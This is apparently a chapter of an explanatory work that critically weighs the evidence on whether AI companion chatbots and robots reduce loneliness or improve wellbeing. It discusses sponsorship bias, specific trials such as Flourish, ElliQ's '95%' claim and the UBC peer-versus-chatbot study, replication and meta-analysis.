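The seventh premise is that the researchers reported everything they did and found. Readers can rarely check this directly, so it helps to know who designed the study, who held the data and who gains if the product looks good. A financial interest mostly influences a study through choices that researchers with no stake in the product also make, so it isn't evidence of dishonesty.

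### How an interest can shape an honest study

Even when a company hires competent researchers to test its companion app and they follow every rule, their design choices can affect the result. A waitlist comparison group is inexpensive and easy to defend, but it is more likely than an active control to make the app look effective. The more scales the researchers use, the more likely it is that one will improve by chance. A six-week study fits into a university term, but it may end before a benefit fades.

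The company can also influence what happens after the trial. A pilot with disappointing results may go unpublished simply because nobody makes time to write it up. If the company holds the chat logs, it decides which questions outside researchers can investigate.

Testing many outcomes and publishing selectively can together produce a favourable paper about an app that has no effect, even if every number in the paper is correct. A trial of such an app with 11 independent outcomes has a 24% chance of at least one significant result in the app's favour. If the company runs four such trials and publishes only the best, the chance of a favourable paper rises to about 67%.

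*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that researchers who study sponsorship also list as sources of bias the framing of the question and "spin", meaning conclusions that sound better than the results.

### Evidence from medicine

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from studies of drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

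By the usual checklists, the sponsored studies were at least as good as the others. The reviewers found no difference in how well the two groups handled random assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets the real treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias comes from something the checklists miss. One possible source is an easy comparison, which can make a treatment look good even in a perfectly conducted trial.

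Alternatively, companies may pay for trials only when they already have good reason to think a product works. That might explain some of the favourable results, but it wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

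Cochrane also describes the findings on harms as similar in sponsored and other studies, but this comparison is based on only four papers. The ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too imprecise to show that sponsorship makes no difference to how studies report harm.

We can only guess how well these medical figures apply to companion apps. The bias could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a company can sell a companion app without running a trial and may need one mainly for marketing. The medical evidence is a reason to be somewhat more cautious about a company's favourable results, but not to ignore them.

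### The Flourish trial

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app built around Sunnie, a chatbot that its makers call a coach and companion. Sunnie asks about the user's mood, discusses it and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or paying someone a compliment. Two of the paper's six authors, Julie Cachia and Xuan Zhao, are employees and directors of Flourish Science, the company that makes the app. A third, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and holds shares in it. The paper discloses these ties on its first page. The other three authors ran recruitment and data collection and declared no conflicts.

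In autumn 2024 the team randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to the Flourish app or a waitlist for six weeks. They asked the app group to use it at least two days a week. Survey software made the assignments, so no one could steer particular students into the app group. About the same share of each group answered the last survey (74% with the app and 70% without).

The table lists the 11 outcomes in the paper's main results, ordered from the smallest p-value to the largest. The changes come from the published averages at the start and at week 6. The p-values come from the statistical model the team used to test whether the groups followed different trends.

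| Outcome (range of scores) | Change with the app | Change on the waitlist | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (0–12) | +0.56 | −0.10 | 0.013 |
| Positive mood overall (0–36) | +0.45 | −1.27 | 0.020 |
| Cheerfulness (0–12) | +0.01 | −0.52 | 0.025 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | +0.33 | −0.63 | 0.030 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.47 | +0.07 | 0.032 |
| Resilience (6–30) | +0.64 | −0.31 | 0.036 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −0.24 | −1.74 | 0.037 |
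| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.48 | −0.20 | 0.040 |
| Closeness to the university (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.072 |
| Energy (0–12) | −0.09 | −0.65 | 0.212 |
| Negative mood overall (0–36) | −0.55 | −0.50 | 0.933 |

Eight of the 11 p-values are below 0.05, but none would be significant after a Bonferroni correction (p < 0.0045 for 11 tests) or a Holm correction. Calm, cheerfulness and energy are parts of overall positive mood, so it would be fairer to count eight outcomes instead of 11. The smallest p-value would then be 0.020, still above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625.

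Controlling the false discovery rate, as Kirk and colleagues did, is more lenient. Nine of the 11 outcomes pass at a rate of 10%, but none pass at 5%. Each result is therefore fairly weak on its own, though nearly all point the same way. A real, general improvement would produce this pattern, but the same students filled in every scale, so it would also appear if students who had received a free app tended to answer more cheerfully.

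The strongest single result is for positive mood at week 6, when the app group scored higher than the waitlist group (d = 0.33, p = 0.002). That p-value passes a correction for 11 tests, but the team compared positive mood at three follow-ups. The app group had also started slightly ahead, and adjusting for that reduces d to about 0.26.

The effect on loneliness was smaller, at about 0.17 standard deviations. Loneliness fell by 0.28 points more with the app than without it. The difference would be about the same if between a quarter and a third of the students had improved by one step on one of the three questions and the rest had not changed.

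The study found no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress, which are not in the table. The researchers suggest this is because the students were mostly healthy and used the app lightly. That is reasonable, since people with few symptoms have little room to improve.

The abstract is more favorable than the rest of the paper. It lists closeness to the community as a significant benefit, although the p-value was 0.07, and omits the results for depression, anxiety and stress. The main text reports both accurately.

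The paper names no single primary outcome, so whether its p-value of 0.04 needs correcting for multiple comparisons depends on the preregistered plan. It needs no correction if the plan singled out loneliness, but the full correction applies if the plan gave every scale equal weight. The team has published its plan, data and code, so other researchers can check this and rerun the analysis.

The team also used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the app. This was important because only 43% of the app group used it at least twice a week throughout. Analyzing only those students would probably have produced a more favorable but less reliable result.

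The researchers acknowledge that, because the control group was a waitlist, they can't rule out demand characteristics or a general benefit from feeling supported. In response, they cite students' written comments. When asked what using the app was like, 58% described better wellbeing. But a student who wanted to please the researchers would have written the same thing. The instructions had also introduced Flourish as a "science-based well-being app", which gave students a fairly strong hint that it was expected to help.

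These weaknesses also appear in university research, where many teams use waitlists, long lists of outcomes and short trials. De Freitas has also published findings less welcome to the industry, including that relief from loneliness doesn't build up from one session to the next. The Flourish trial is reasonable evidence that the app gives students a small lift in positive mood compared with nothing. It can't show how much of that lift comes from the chatbot, and the researchers suspect that the social benefits came partly from Sunnie prompting students to do things with other people. An app that encourages long private conversations might not have the same effect.

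The company has planned more demanding tests. MedPath's *Longitudinal Well-Being Study* describes a trial with 200 students, a three-month follow-up and a comparison group that receives mental health resources each week and reflects on how to use them. Its primary outcomes include depression and anxiety, and it is listed as not yet recruiting. A larger company trial, *Study of Student Flourishing*, planned to enrol 2,500 students and finish in April 2026. Both trials give the comparison group something to read, which is a better test than a waitlist, although students can easily ignore a list of links.

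### Woebot and Zenny

Developers have been involved in chatbot trials from early on. One of the first randomised trials, published in 2017, tested the therapy chatbot Woebot on 70 students with raised levels of depression and anxiety. One of its three authors, Alison Darcy, founded the company behind Woebot. Depressive symptoms fell in the Woebot group but not in the comparison group, according to *An Automated Conversational Agent Self-Help Program* (Foran, Kubb and colleagues, 2024). With about 35 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.67 or more, so the true benefit was probably smaller than it found.

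Meta funded a much larger trial by Foran and colleagues. They recruited 1,345 US adults through Facebook and Instagram and randomised them to Zenny, a self-help chatbot on Meta's WhatsApp, or to links to free wellness websites. They predicted that Zenny would do better. After about a month, scores on the 100-point WHO-5 wellbeing scale had risen by 5.9 points with Zenny and 5.6 with the websites, a difference that was not statistically significant.

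This null result makes a medium-sized advantage for either Zenny or the websites very unlikely. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 3 points in favour of the websites to about 3 in favour of Zenny. But only 42% of participants answered the final survey. Only 375 of the 949 people assigned to Zenny engaged with it in the first month, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of offering people a self-help chatbot than about the effect of using one.

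The paper's conflict-of-interest statement reads "None declared", although seven of the 12 authors list Meta as their employer. The paper discloses the affiliations on its first page and the funding in its acknowledgements, but anyone comparing trials by their conflict-of-interest statements alone would count this one as independent.

### A "95% reduction in loneliness"

The best-known figure about any companion robot, a 95% reduction in loneliness, comes from a joint press release by a state agency and the robot's manufacturer. NYSOFA and Intuition Robotics' *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness* (2023) announced results from New York, where the State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA) gives the talking robot ElliQ to older adults. Others soon repeated the claim, as in ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023). It was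 still circulating in February 2026, when Small wrote in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* (2026) that ElliQ was "reducing loneliness by 95%".

The agency's director described the figure to Fortune (2023) as the share of users who reported feeling less lonely. Taken literally, the claim would instead mean that people lost nearly all their loneliness. If 95 out of 100 people each dropped by one point on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, and the other five didn't change, 95% would be less lonely, but the average score would have fallen by less than one point.

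The 95% figure also comes from fewer people than the coverage suggested. ICAA described a pilot with more than 800 New Yorkers. Nearly two months later, Fortune reported that just over 300 had received a robot so far and that the agency planned to deploy 834. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) attributes the 95% to 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. It does not give the question they answered.

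More is known about a wider survey by Intuition Robotics, which included some of the same New Yorkers. The company approached 278 users in the United States and Canada, and 173 responded. In *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) wrote that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents". Broadbent and colleagues report that 80% of respondents to the same survey agreed or strongly agreed that having the robot around made them feel less lonely. The higher figure may include people who agreed only slightly. The share who reported a better quality of life rises from 74% to 90% when the researchers count people who chose "somewhat better".

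These surveys can't show how much loneliness fell, because nobody measured it before the robot arrived and again afterwards. Instead, users judged whether the robot made them less lonely, and the robot itself asked them the questions. Being asked this by a friendly machine puts strong pressure on users to say yes.

The people who answered had also used ElliQ on more days than those who did not. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely with the robot, the share who felt less lonely would fall from 80% of those who answered to about 50% of everyone approached. The 50% would still leave out people who gave the robot back in the first month.

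Some users value ElliQ a great deal. Fortune interviewed a widow who wondered whether she could have got through her first months of grief without it. When she fell, the robot heard her and called a neighbour. Her account is good evidence that ElliQ can matter to a user, but not of how common that is.

Intuition Robotics employs some of the people who wrote the 2024 paper, and one of them, Elizabeth Broadbent of the University of Auckland, told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that the study was "primarily run by the company itself". The article adds that the study had "randomized controls", but the paper describes no control group. The confusion may have started with the company's blog, which mentions a "randomized group of users", but surveying randomly chosen users is different from randomly assigning who gets a robot.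 Broadbent and her co-authors were more careful than the headline writers, and called for randomised trials that use validated questionnaires.

At least one randomised trial had already taken place. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* lists a completed trial in Toronto and San Francisco with 54 people aged 70 or over who lived alone. Half received ElliQ for eight weeks while the rest waited. PlainTrial lists the primary outcome as the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale and the dates as March 2019 to July 2020, so the final months overlapped with the pandemic. The organisers had hoped to recruit 100 people, and with 54 they could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.76 or more. Even so, the trial's results would be better evidence about loneliness than the 95% figure, because it measured loneliness before and after and had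 a comparison group.

### MIT and OpenAI

A developer's involvement doesn't guarantee a flattering result. The 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues had 11 authors, four from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and seven from the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions that combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic.

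| | Any topic | Set personal topics | Set impersonal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ordinary ChatGPT | Such as what one is grateful for | Such as history and technology |
| Neutral voice | Professional manner | Same topics | Same topics |
| Engaging voice | More expressive and responsive | Same topics | Same topics |

The team measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. The results were unfavourable to ChatGPT. People who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and with more problematic use, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

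These findings are also weaker evidence than they may appear, and results unfavourable to a sponsor need the same checks as favourable ones. The researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT and what they talked about, but not how long they talked. Average use ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone who had a lonely month might have talked to the chatbot more because they were lonely. The first version of the paper nevertheless has a heading which states that daily use "impacts" loneliness.

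Across the whole sample, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. The researchers did not present the fall in loneliness as a benefit of ChatGPT. They pointed out that they had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Like the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, this trial could show whether one version was worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without any of them. Comparing versions helps a company decide how to design a voice mode, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to start using a chatbot.

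The trial doesn't contradict the medical evidence, which concerns averages across many studies. OpenAI may also have had less to lose from a link between heavy use and loneliness than a company that sells companionship would, because it sells ChatGPT mainly as a general assistant.

### Do only developers have the money and the data?

Developers often reply that nobody else can afford these studies. For robots, this is a serious point. Broadbent told Demaitre that academics can't buy large numbers of robots to give away, and that even PARO, a robotic seal, costs about $3,000 to $5,000. Buying 200 of them would cost $600,000 to $1 million, before researchers' pay. Care home residents can share robots, which reduces the cost, but people who live alone can't.

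The argument is much weaker for chatbots, because an extra user costs little. University researchers have tested Replika against word games, built their own companions and adjusted the warmth of a freely available model, without a companion company running the trials. Public funders have also paid for far larger trials of mental health apps. According to WashU's *Study finds digital therapy app improves student mental health* (2026), the US National Institute of Mental Health supported one such trial. It randomly assigned 6,205 students with or at high risk of anxiety, depression or eating disorders to either an app with guided self-help or a referral to their college's own services.

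HealthDay's *Digital therapy app improves mental health of college students* (2026) reports that that trial followed students for two years. The odds of having a mental disorder were 20% lower in the app group at six weeks and 18% lower at two years. The app delivers cognitive behavioural therapy and isn't a companion, so these results aren't evidence about Replika or ElliQ. The trial does show that public money can pay for a large study with a demanding comparison and a long follow-up.

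The developers' stronger argument for running studies themselves is their access to data. Only the company knows how long every user stays, what they talk about and when they leave. Outside researchers have to ask users to donate their chats, and only 237 of the 1,131 people in the survey of Character.AI users did. The company is also the only one that can randomise a feature among people who chose the product for themselves, which would avoid many of the problems with both paid volunteers and surveys of existing users.

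Researchers often need a company's help, but they can accept it without letting the company run the whole study. In the Toronto and San Francisco trial of ElliQ, staff from its maker, Intuition Robotics, helped install the robots in people's homes, but the sponsor was Baycrest, a Toronto centre for the care of older people.

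## Whether the results replicate

The eighth premise is that other teams find the same result. Even a trial with a fair comparison, enough people and complete reporting can be wrong, because of chance or something peculiar to its laboratory, participants or software.

### What counts as a replication

A direct replication repeats the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants. A conceptual replication tests the same claim in another way, for example with a different chatbot or a different loneliness scale. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) distinguishes both from *reproducing* a result, which means rerunning the analysis on the original data. Several teams studying AI companions have published their data, so outsiders can now rerun their analyses. This would reveal mistakes in the analysis, but not whether the sample was unrepresentative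 by chance.

If a direct replication fails, the first result may have been a fluke or may have depended on an unreported detail. If a conceptual replication fails, the original result may still hold for the chatbot studied, but the claim is narrower than it seemed.

Many results that seem to contradict each other come from teams that asked different questions. One team can correctly find that people feel less lonely five minutes after a chat, and another that they are no less lonely two weeks later.

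Chance alone can also make a replication look like a failure. The invented trial had 50 people per group, a d of 0.4 and a p-value just under 0.05. If the true effect is exactly 0.4, an identical repeat has only about an even chance of reaching significance. Each trial's result has a standard error of 0.2, so the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the results can differ by up to 1.96 × 0.28 = 0.55 without differing significantly. A repeat that found a d of −0.1 would still be compatible with the first trial. For 80% power, the second team would need about twice as many people, since (2.80 / 1.96)² ≈ 2, and more if the winner's curse had inflated the first result.

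Psychology findings often fail to replicate. *Crisis Ahead?* reports that in the best-known test, a large collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and found that 39 replicated. The review also warns against explaining away every failure. Two studies always differ somehow, so a defender can always blame a difference, but a claim defended this way against every failure is no longer testable.

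### The headline results

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the best-known chatbot study. The 95% figure for ElliQ, the talking robot for older adults, would be hard to replicate because the published account doesn't include the question users answered.

De Freitas and colleagues replicated their own result. In each experiment that measured loneliness before and after a chat, people reported less of it straight afterwards. The results also favoured the companion in the experiment that measured loneliness only afterwards. The immediate relief is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But one team ran all the experiments, using online panels and 100-point ratings each time, so a flaw in that method could have affected them all.

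An outside team could check the result cheaply. The caring companion outperformed the formal assistant with an effect size of d = 0.38, and a 15-minute experiment with about 110 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. The likely obstacle is the lack of reward for replication, since journals tend to prefer new findings.

Among robot studies, the trials of PARO, a robotic seal, come closest to a series of replications. Different teams have tested it against usual care, but with different session lengths, outcomes and residents. When Abbott and colleagues combined the four trials that measured depression, the average effect was close to zero.

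### Robot experiments that researchers have repeated

Researchers have directly tested how well some other findings about robots replicate, though none of these experiments was about wellbeing. *Crisis Ahead?* describes four projects. One team repeated its own experiment in three ways, shown in the first three rows of the table.

| What the team repeated | What changed | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
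| Its own robot experiment, originally with 42 people | Only the sample | 200 | Most of the original results did not recur |
| The same experiment | A different robot | 140 | Most did not recur |
| The same experiment | Online instead of in person | 396 | Most did not recur |
| A study of socially desirable answers given to a computer | A humanoid robot instead of a computer | 107 | No significant effect |
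| An experiment with a physical robot | A virtual-reality version of the robot | 38 | Did not match the original |
| The joint Simon effect, in which sharing a task with a partner changes how fast people respond | Three laboratories, in Germany, the US and Mexico | 47, 51 and 72 | The effect recurred, but two sites lost the data for a second hypothesis |

The first project is the most informative because it includes a direct replication nearly five times the size of the original. The team concluded that its original main finding had been a false positive. The virtual-reality study is much weaker evidence, since 38 people are too few to detect most effects and a simulated robot may not affect people the way a real one does.

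The study of socially desirable answers is relevant to the ElliQ survey because the robot itself asked its users the questions. If people don't flatter a robot that questions them, the survey is a little more believable. But the study had only 107 people in two groups and could reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.54 or more, so it could have missed a smaller amount of flattery.

Nwagwu, Schneider and colleagues, however, report a partial replication in *The Benefits of Sound Resound*. In their study, character-like sounds made a robot seem socially warmer to 30 people in person, as in an earlier online study.

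These few replication attempts can't establish what share of robot findings would replicate. The team behind the largest project repeated its experiment because it already doubted the result, and doubtful results are less likely to replicate.

A replication can also fail before any robot is tested. Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, planned to test whether two robots, NAO and Pepper, affect people's performance just by being in the room. Psychologists have long reported this effect for human observers, so the team first tried to reproduce it with a person watching. In one study, 45 people matched coloured shapes on a tablet and answered questions about an invented country, either alone or with an observer behind them. The observer made no significant difference. In a second study, the team moved the observer closer and paid people 20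 pence for each correct sum. They again found no detectable effect, and they never tested the robots.

The first study had 25 people alone and 20 observed, so it could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.84 or more. That makes it weak evidence against an effect of human observers. Stopping was still sensible, because if a human observer makes no measurable difference, finding no difference for a robot can't show that people treat it like a person. For the same reason, companion trials that include a human partner need a third group with neither the AI nor the human.

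Robots are expensive, vary between laboratories and often run on code that other teams can't use, which makes replication slow. Some researchers have proposed a "Many Robots" project in which several laboratories would repeat important experiments together. *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies* (IEEE RO-MAN, 2025) reports that a first workshop in 2024 discussed the practical difficulties, and that the second was still working out which experiments to repeat.

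### A classmate, a chatbot or one sentence a day

The closest independent test of whether a companion chatbot relieves loneliness is *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, a University of British Columbia study by Li, Folk and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. All three groups used the messaging app Discord.

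The team designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend. It listened, acknowledged feelings, encouraged students to enjoy their good news and asked follow-up questions. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that Sam ran on GPT-4o mini. Students had to send only one message a day but averaged eight to ten, whether their partner was Sam or a person.

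Scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer, and by about 2% both with the chatbot, Sam, and with the journal. But UBC Psychology reports that students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling. In *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li told Hepburn that only the students with a human partner felt less isolated and had a more positive mood than at the start.

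De Freitas, whose own experiments favoured companions, raises two objections. The human pairs had met briefly in person before they began texting, which could make a partner easier to imagine and harder to ignore. They were also potential friends at the same university. When the chat rooms stayed open for an optional extra week, 33% of the human pairs kept talking, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers, and some pairs exchanged contact details.

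A university deciding whether to pair up its new students or give them a chatbot would want the benefits of a possible friendship included. But the trial can't show that a person's messages work better than identical messages from a chatbot would. Researchers could test that by pairing each student with someone at a distant university whom they would never meet.

The other objection is that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that Sam had a built-in memory and could bring up a barbecue that a student had mentioned days before. That largely answers the objection, although we can't tell from an interview how reliably the memory worked. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, memory made no difference to how engaging people found the chatbot, so poor memory might not explain the result.

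The small size of the groups is a more serious limit. If the 296 students were split evenly, each group had about 99, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.40 or more. The trial of the wellbeing app Flourish found an effect on loneliness of about 0.17. If Sam's true effect were that size, a trial with groups of 99 would miss it nearly four times out of five. The human group also provided less information than its size suggests, because people who text each other affect each other's scores.

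The results may also depend on who is studied. New students are at risk of loneliness, but they can meet potential friends at every lecture. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. The trial also found no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier.

Sam probably didn't fail for lack of warmth. The team used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations and found that Sam showed much more empathy than the human partners, but the students showed less empathy to Sam than to each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they get to support someone else. This is a hypothesis, since the trial didn't vary how much support students gave. Researchers could test it by giving some users a companion that asks for help.

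### Advice compared with small talk

Luettgau and colleagues tested a different claim, that discussing a personal problem with an AI leaves people better off. They found no lasting advantage over chatting about hobbies.

The two groups differed less than the comparison suggests, because GPT-4o also gave advice in the hobby conversations, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Of the participants in those conversations, 59.5% said they had followed some of it, compared with 75.6% of the advice group. The trial therefore shows that advice on health, careers or relationships added no lasting benefit to a friendly chat that already included some suggestions, which doesn't mean that advice is useless.

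The average change could be zero even if some people improved a lot and others got much worse. The team checked for this with short questionnaires on depression and anxiety. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of people rose above the threshold for likely illness or had a clear rise in symptoms. The rates were similar whatever people had discussed, but there was no group without AI for comparison.

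People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in wellbeing than people who didn't. The same was true in the hobbies group, where the difference was slightly larger (0.17 against 0.11 at follow-up). Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some people may also have reported both because they thought the study expected it.

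The trial fits the finding that benefits are short-lived. Wellbeing rose after the conversations about hobbies but was roughly back to its starting level at the follow-up.

### What these trials contradict

Neither trial measured loneliness right after a single chat with a companion, so neither is a failed replication of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. The table compares the main claims with the independent evidence.

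| Claim | Main support | Independent test | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chat brings short-term relief | Four experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Sam eased negative mood more than journaling did | The claim stands, though the test was of mood and not loneliness |
| Loneliness falls over several weeks | The Flourish trial, against a waitlist | Sam did no better than journaling, and Replika no better than word games | A medium benefit is unlikely, but a small one is possible |
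| A chatbot does as well as a person | One 15-minute session with an online stranger | A classmate reduced loneliness over two weeks and Sam did not | The claim looks doubtful over weeks and is still uncertain for one session |
| Personal advice from AI has lasting benefits | Users' own opinions | No advantage over talking about hobbies | The claim fails for a single session with GPT-4o |

Together, the two student trials are stronger evidence against a lasting fall in loneliness than either is alone. The Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano used a commercial companion, a three-week schedule and a different comparison activity, and it also found no significant effect. Two teams using different products are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But both trials were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and their participants had not sought out a companion.

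Li told Hepburn that, in the study in the third row, students who texted a peer ended up less lonely than the journal group, while Sam's users did not. As in the comparison of a companion with YouTube, this doesn't establish that texting a peer reduced loneliness more than texting the chatbot. Loneliness fell by 9% in the peer group and 2% in the chatbot group, which suggests that it did, but Li and colleagues conclude in their abstract only that texting a peer "may be more effective".

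### What an average can and can't repair

When trials disagree, or are too small to be informative, researchers often combine them in a meta-analysis. The usual method calculates a weighted average:

average effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is a trial's standard error, and τ (tau) is how much the true effect varies between trials. If the true effect doesn't vary, τ is zero and large trials count far more than small ones. As τ grows, the trials count more equally.

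Suppose three trials with 18 people per group each find a d of 0.8, and one with 400 per group finds 0.1. If τ is zero, each small trial gets a weight of 9, the large one gets 200, and the average is 0.18. But these results differ by more than chance would predict, and a standard formula gives a τ of about 0.4. The weights then become 3.7 and 6.1, and the average rises to 0.55. The higher average is reasonable if the small trials really tested more effective products. If journals published them only because they had lucky results, the medium effect in the meta-analysis is a product of the winner's curse.

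Averaging can't remove a weakness that all the trials share, such as a waitlist comparison. It also doesn't help to combine trials that compared the chatbot with different alternatives. If six trials find a d of 0.5 against a waitlist, and four equally precise ones find 0.2 against another activity, the average is 0.38. That figure is too low for someone who would otherwise do nothing and too high for someone choosing between the chatbot and a book.

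### Eleven trials of depression chatbots

These problems combine in the largest pooled result among recent reviews of chatbots and depression. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, found 11 randomised trials, with 2,220 people, that measured symptoms with the PHQ-9. In the table, negative effects mean symptoms fell more with the chatbot.

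| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −0.46 | Close to a medium benefit |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.02 to 0.10 | The average could be large or zero |
| 95% prediction interval | −1.50 to 0.58 | In a new setting, the effect could be very helpful or somewhat harmful |
| Heterogeneity (I²) | 87% | Most of the variation between results is more than chance would produce |
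| Average after adjusting for possible missing trials | −0.13 (−0.47 to 0.21) | Little or no clear benefit |
| Certainty of the evidence | Very low | The lowest of four grades |

The abstract gives a p-value of 0.01 for the average effect, but the 95% interval includes zero, so the p-value must be above 0.05. The interval implies about 0.10. The smaller figure probably comes from a less cautious method, and quoting it alone makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Huang and colleagues describe the effect as not statistically significant.

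Much of the disagreement between trials comes from the 2017 trial of the therapy chatbot Woebot, for which the review reports an effect of −3.30. If that figure were right, a randomly chosen Woebot user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group 99% of the time, which is hard to believe of any self-help programme. Without this trial, heterogeneity falls from 87% to 60%, and the average effect still favours chatbots.

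A d as large as 3.30 can arise when reviewers mistake a standard error for a standard deviation. With about 28 people per group, that mistake would inflate d by a factor of √28, or about 5.3. Dividing 3.30 by 5.3 gives a more ordinary 0.6. Only checking the original data could establish whether this happened.

The other trials are also so varied that the average doesn't describe any particular kind of chatbot. One trial, of a programme called Minder, included 1,210 of the 2,220 people, while another had only three people left in its comparison group. A third tested a chatbot that gave parents information about Covid-19.

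Huang and colleagues rated seven of the trials as having a low risk of bias and four as raising some concerns, mostly because of missing answers. All 11 passed the check on outcome measurement, even though the PHQ-9 is self-reported and participants would usually have known whether they had a chatbot. As with the sponsored drug trials, a good score on a checklist doesn't rule out a comparison that was easy to beat or participants reporting improvement to please the researchers.

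To look for signs of unpublished trials, the team used a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and large ones should cluster near it. If small trials with disappointing results are missing, one side of the plot has too few trials. Two statistical tests for this imbalance gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.04. The team then used the trim-and-fill method, which added three hypothetical trials to restore the balance and shrank the average effect to −0.13.

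The true effect may not be −0.13, because the method assumes that missing trials caused the gap. Small trials may instead find bigger effects for good reasons, such as more careful support for each participant, and with results this varied, the funnel plot can't distinguish the two explanations. The adjustment does show that the apparent benefit depends heavily on the small trials being a fair sample.

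The review also includes an exploratory analysis of which features make a chatbot effective, and at least one of its interpretations seems to be backwards. It treats an effect of −0.94 in a trial with infrequent conversations as a sign that too little interaction limits the benefit. By the review's own definition, −0.94 means that the chatbot group improved a good deal more than the comparison group.

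A second review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions on Depression and Anxiety* (2026), covers 14 trials but doesn't calculate an average effect. Most of the trials reported some benefit, but the benefits were inconsistent. A chatbot called Psy-Bot reduced depression but not anxiety, while ChatGPT reduced anxiety but not depression in patients awaiting surgery. In several trials, people who used the AI improved no more than the comparison group.

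The two reviews don't independently confirm each other, because they share at least two trials. They also combine trials with different kinds of comparison group. In the second review, trials of the chatbots Psy-Bot and Therabot used waitlists for comparison, while another trial compared two versions of one chatbot. Huang and colleagues analysed subgroups by type of AI and style of conversation, but a separate average for each kind of comparison would be more useful to someone deciding whether chatbots work.

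These reviews contain little evidence about companions. Huang and colleagues searched for "Replika", but none of the 11 trials they reviewed tested it. The second review includes a 28-day trial of a companion bot on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but groups it with treatment tools. A therapy chatbot's success or failure isn't evidence about whether companions improve wellbeing.

### When the product changes

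A drug trial remains informative for decades because the drug stays the same, but the models behind AI companions keep changing. Woebot's 2017 trial predates the language models that today's companions use. The week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-4, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024, and Sam used a smaller model from the same family. Developers have since replaced all of these models with newer ones.

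The disappointing results may therefore be out of date, but so may the encouraging ones, which come from equally old models. A newer system might be funnier and remember more, or it might flatter users more and keep them talking longer.

Whether a result carries over to newer chatbots depends on what caused it. A better model can fix the repetition and forgetfulness that put people off Mitsuku, an older chatbot. Sam was already more empathetic than the students' human partners, so an even more empathetic successor might not reduce loneliness either. If Sam failed because it didn't give students someone to care for, or a chance to make a friend on campus, better conversation would help only if users came to feel that the chatbot needed them.

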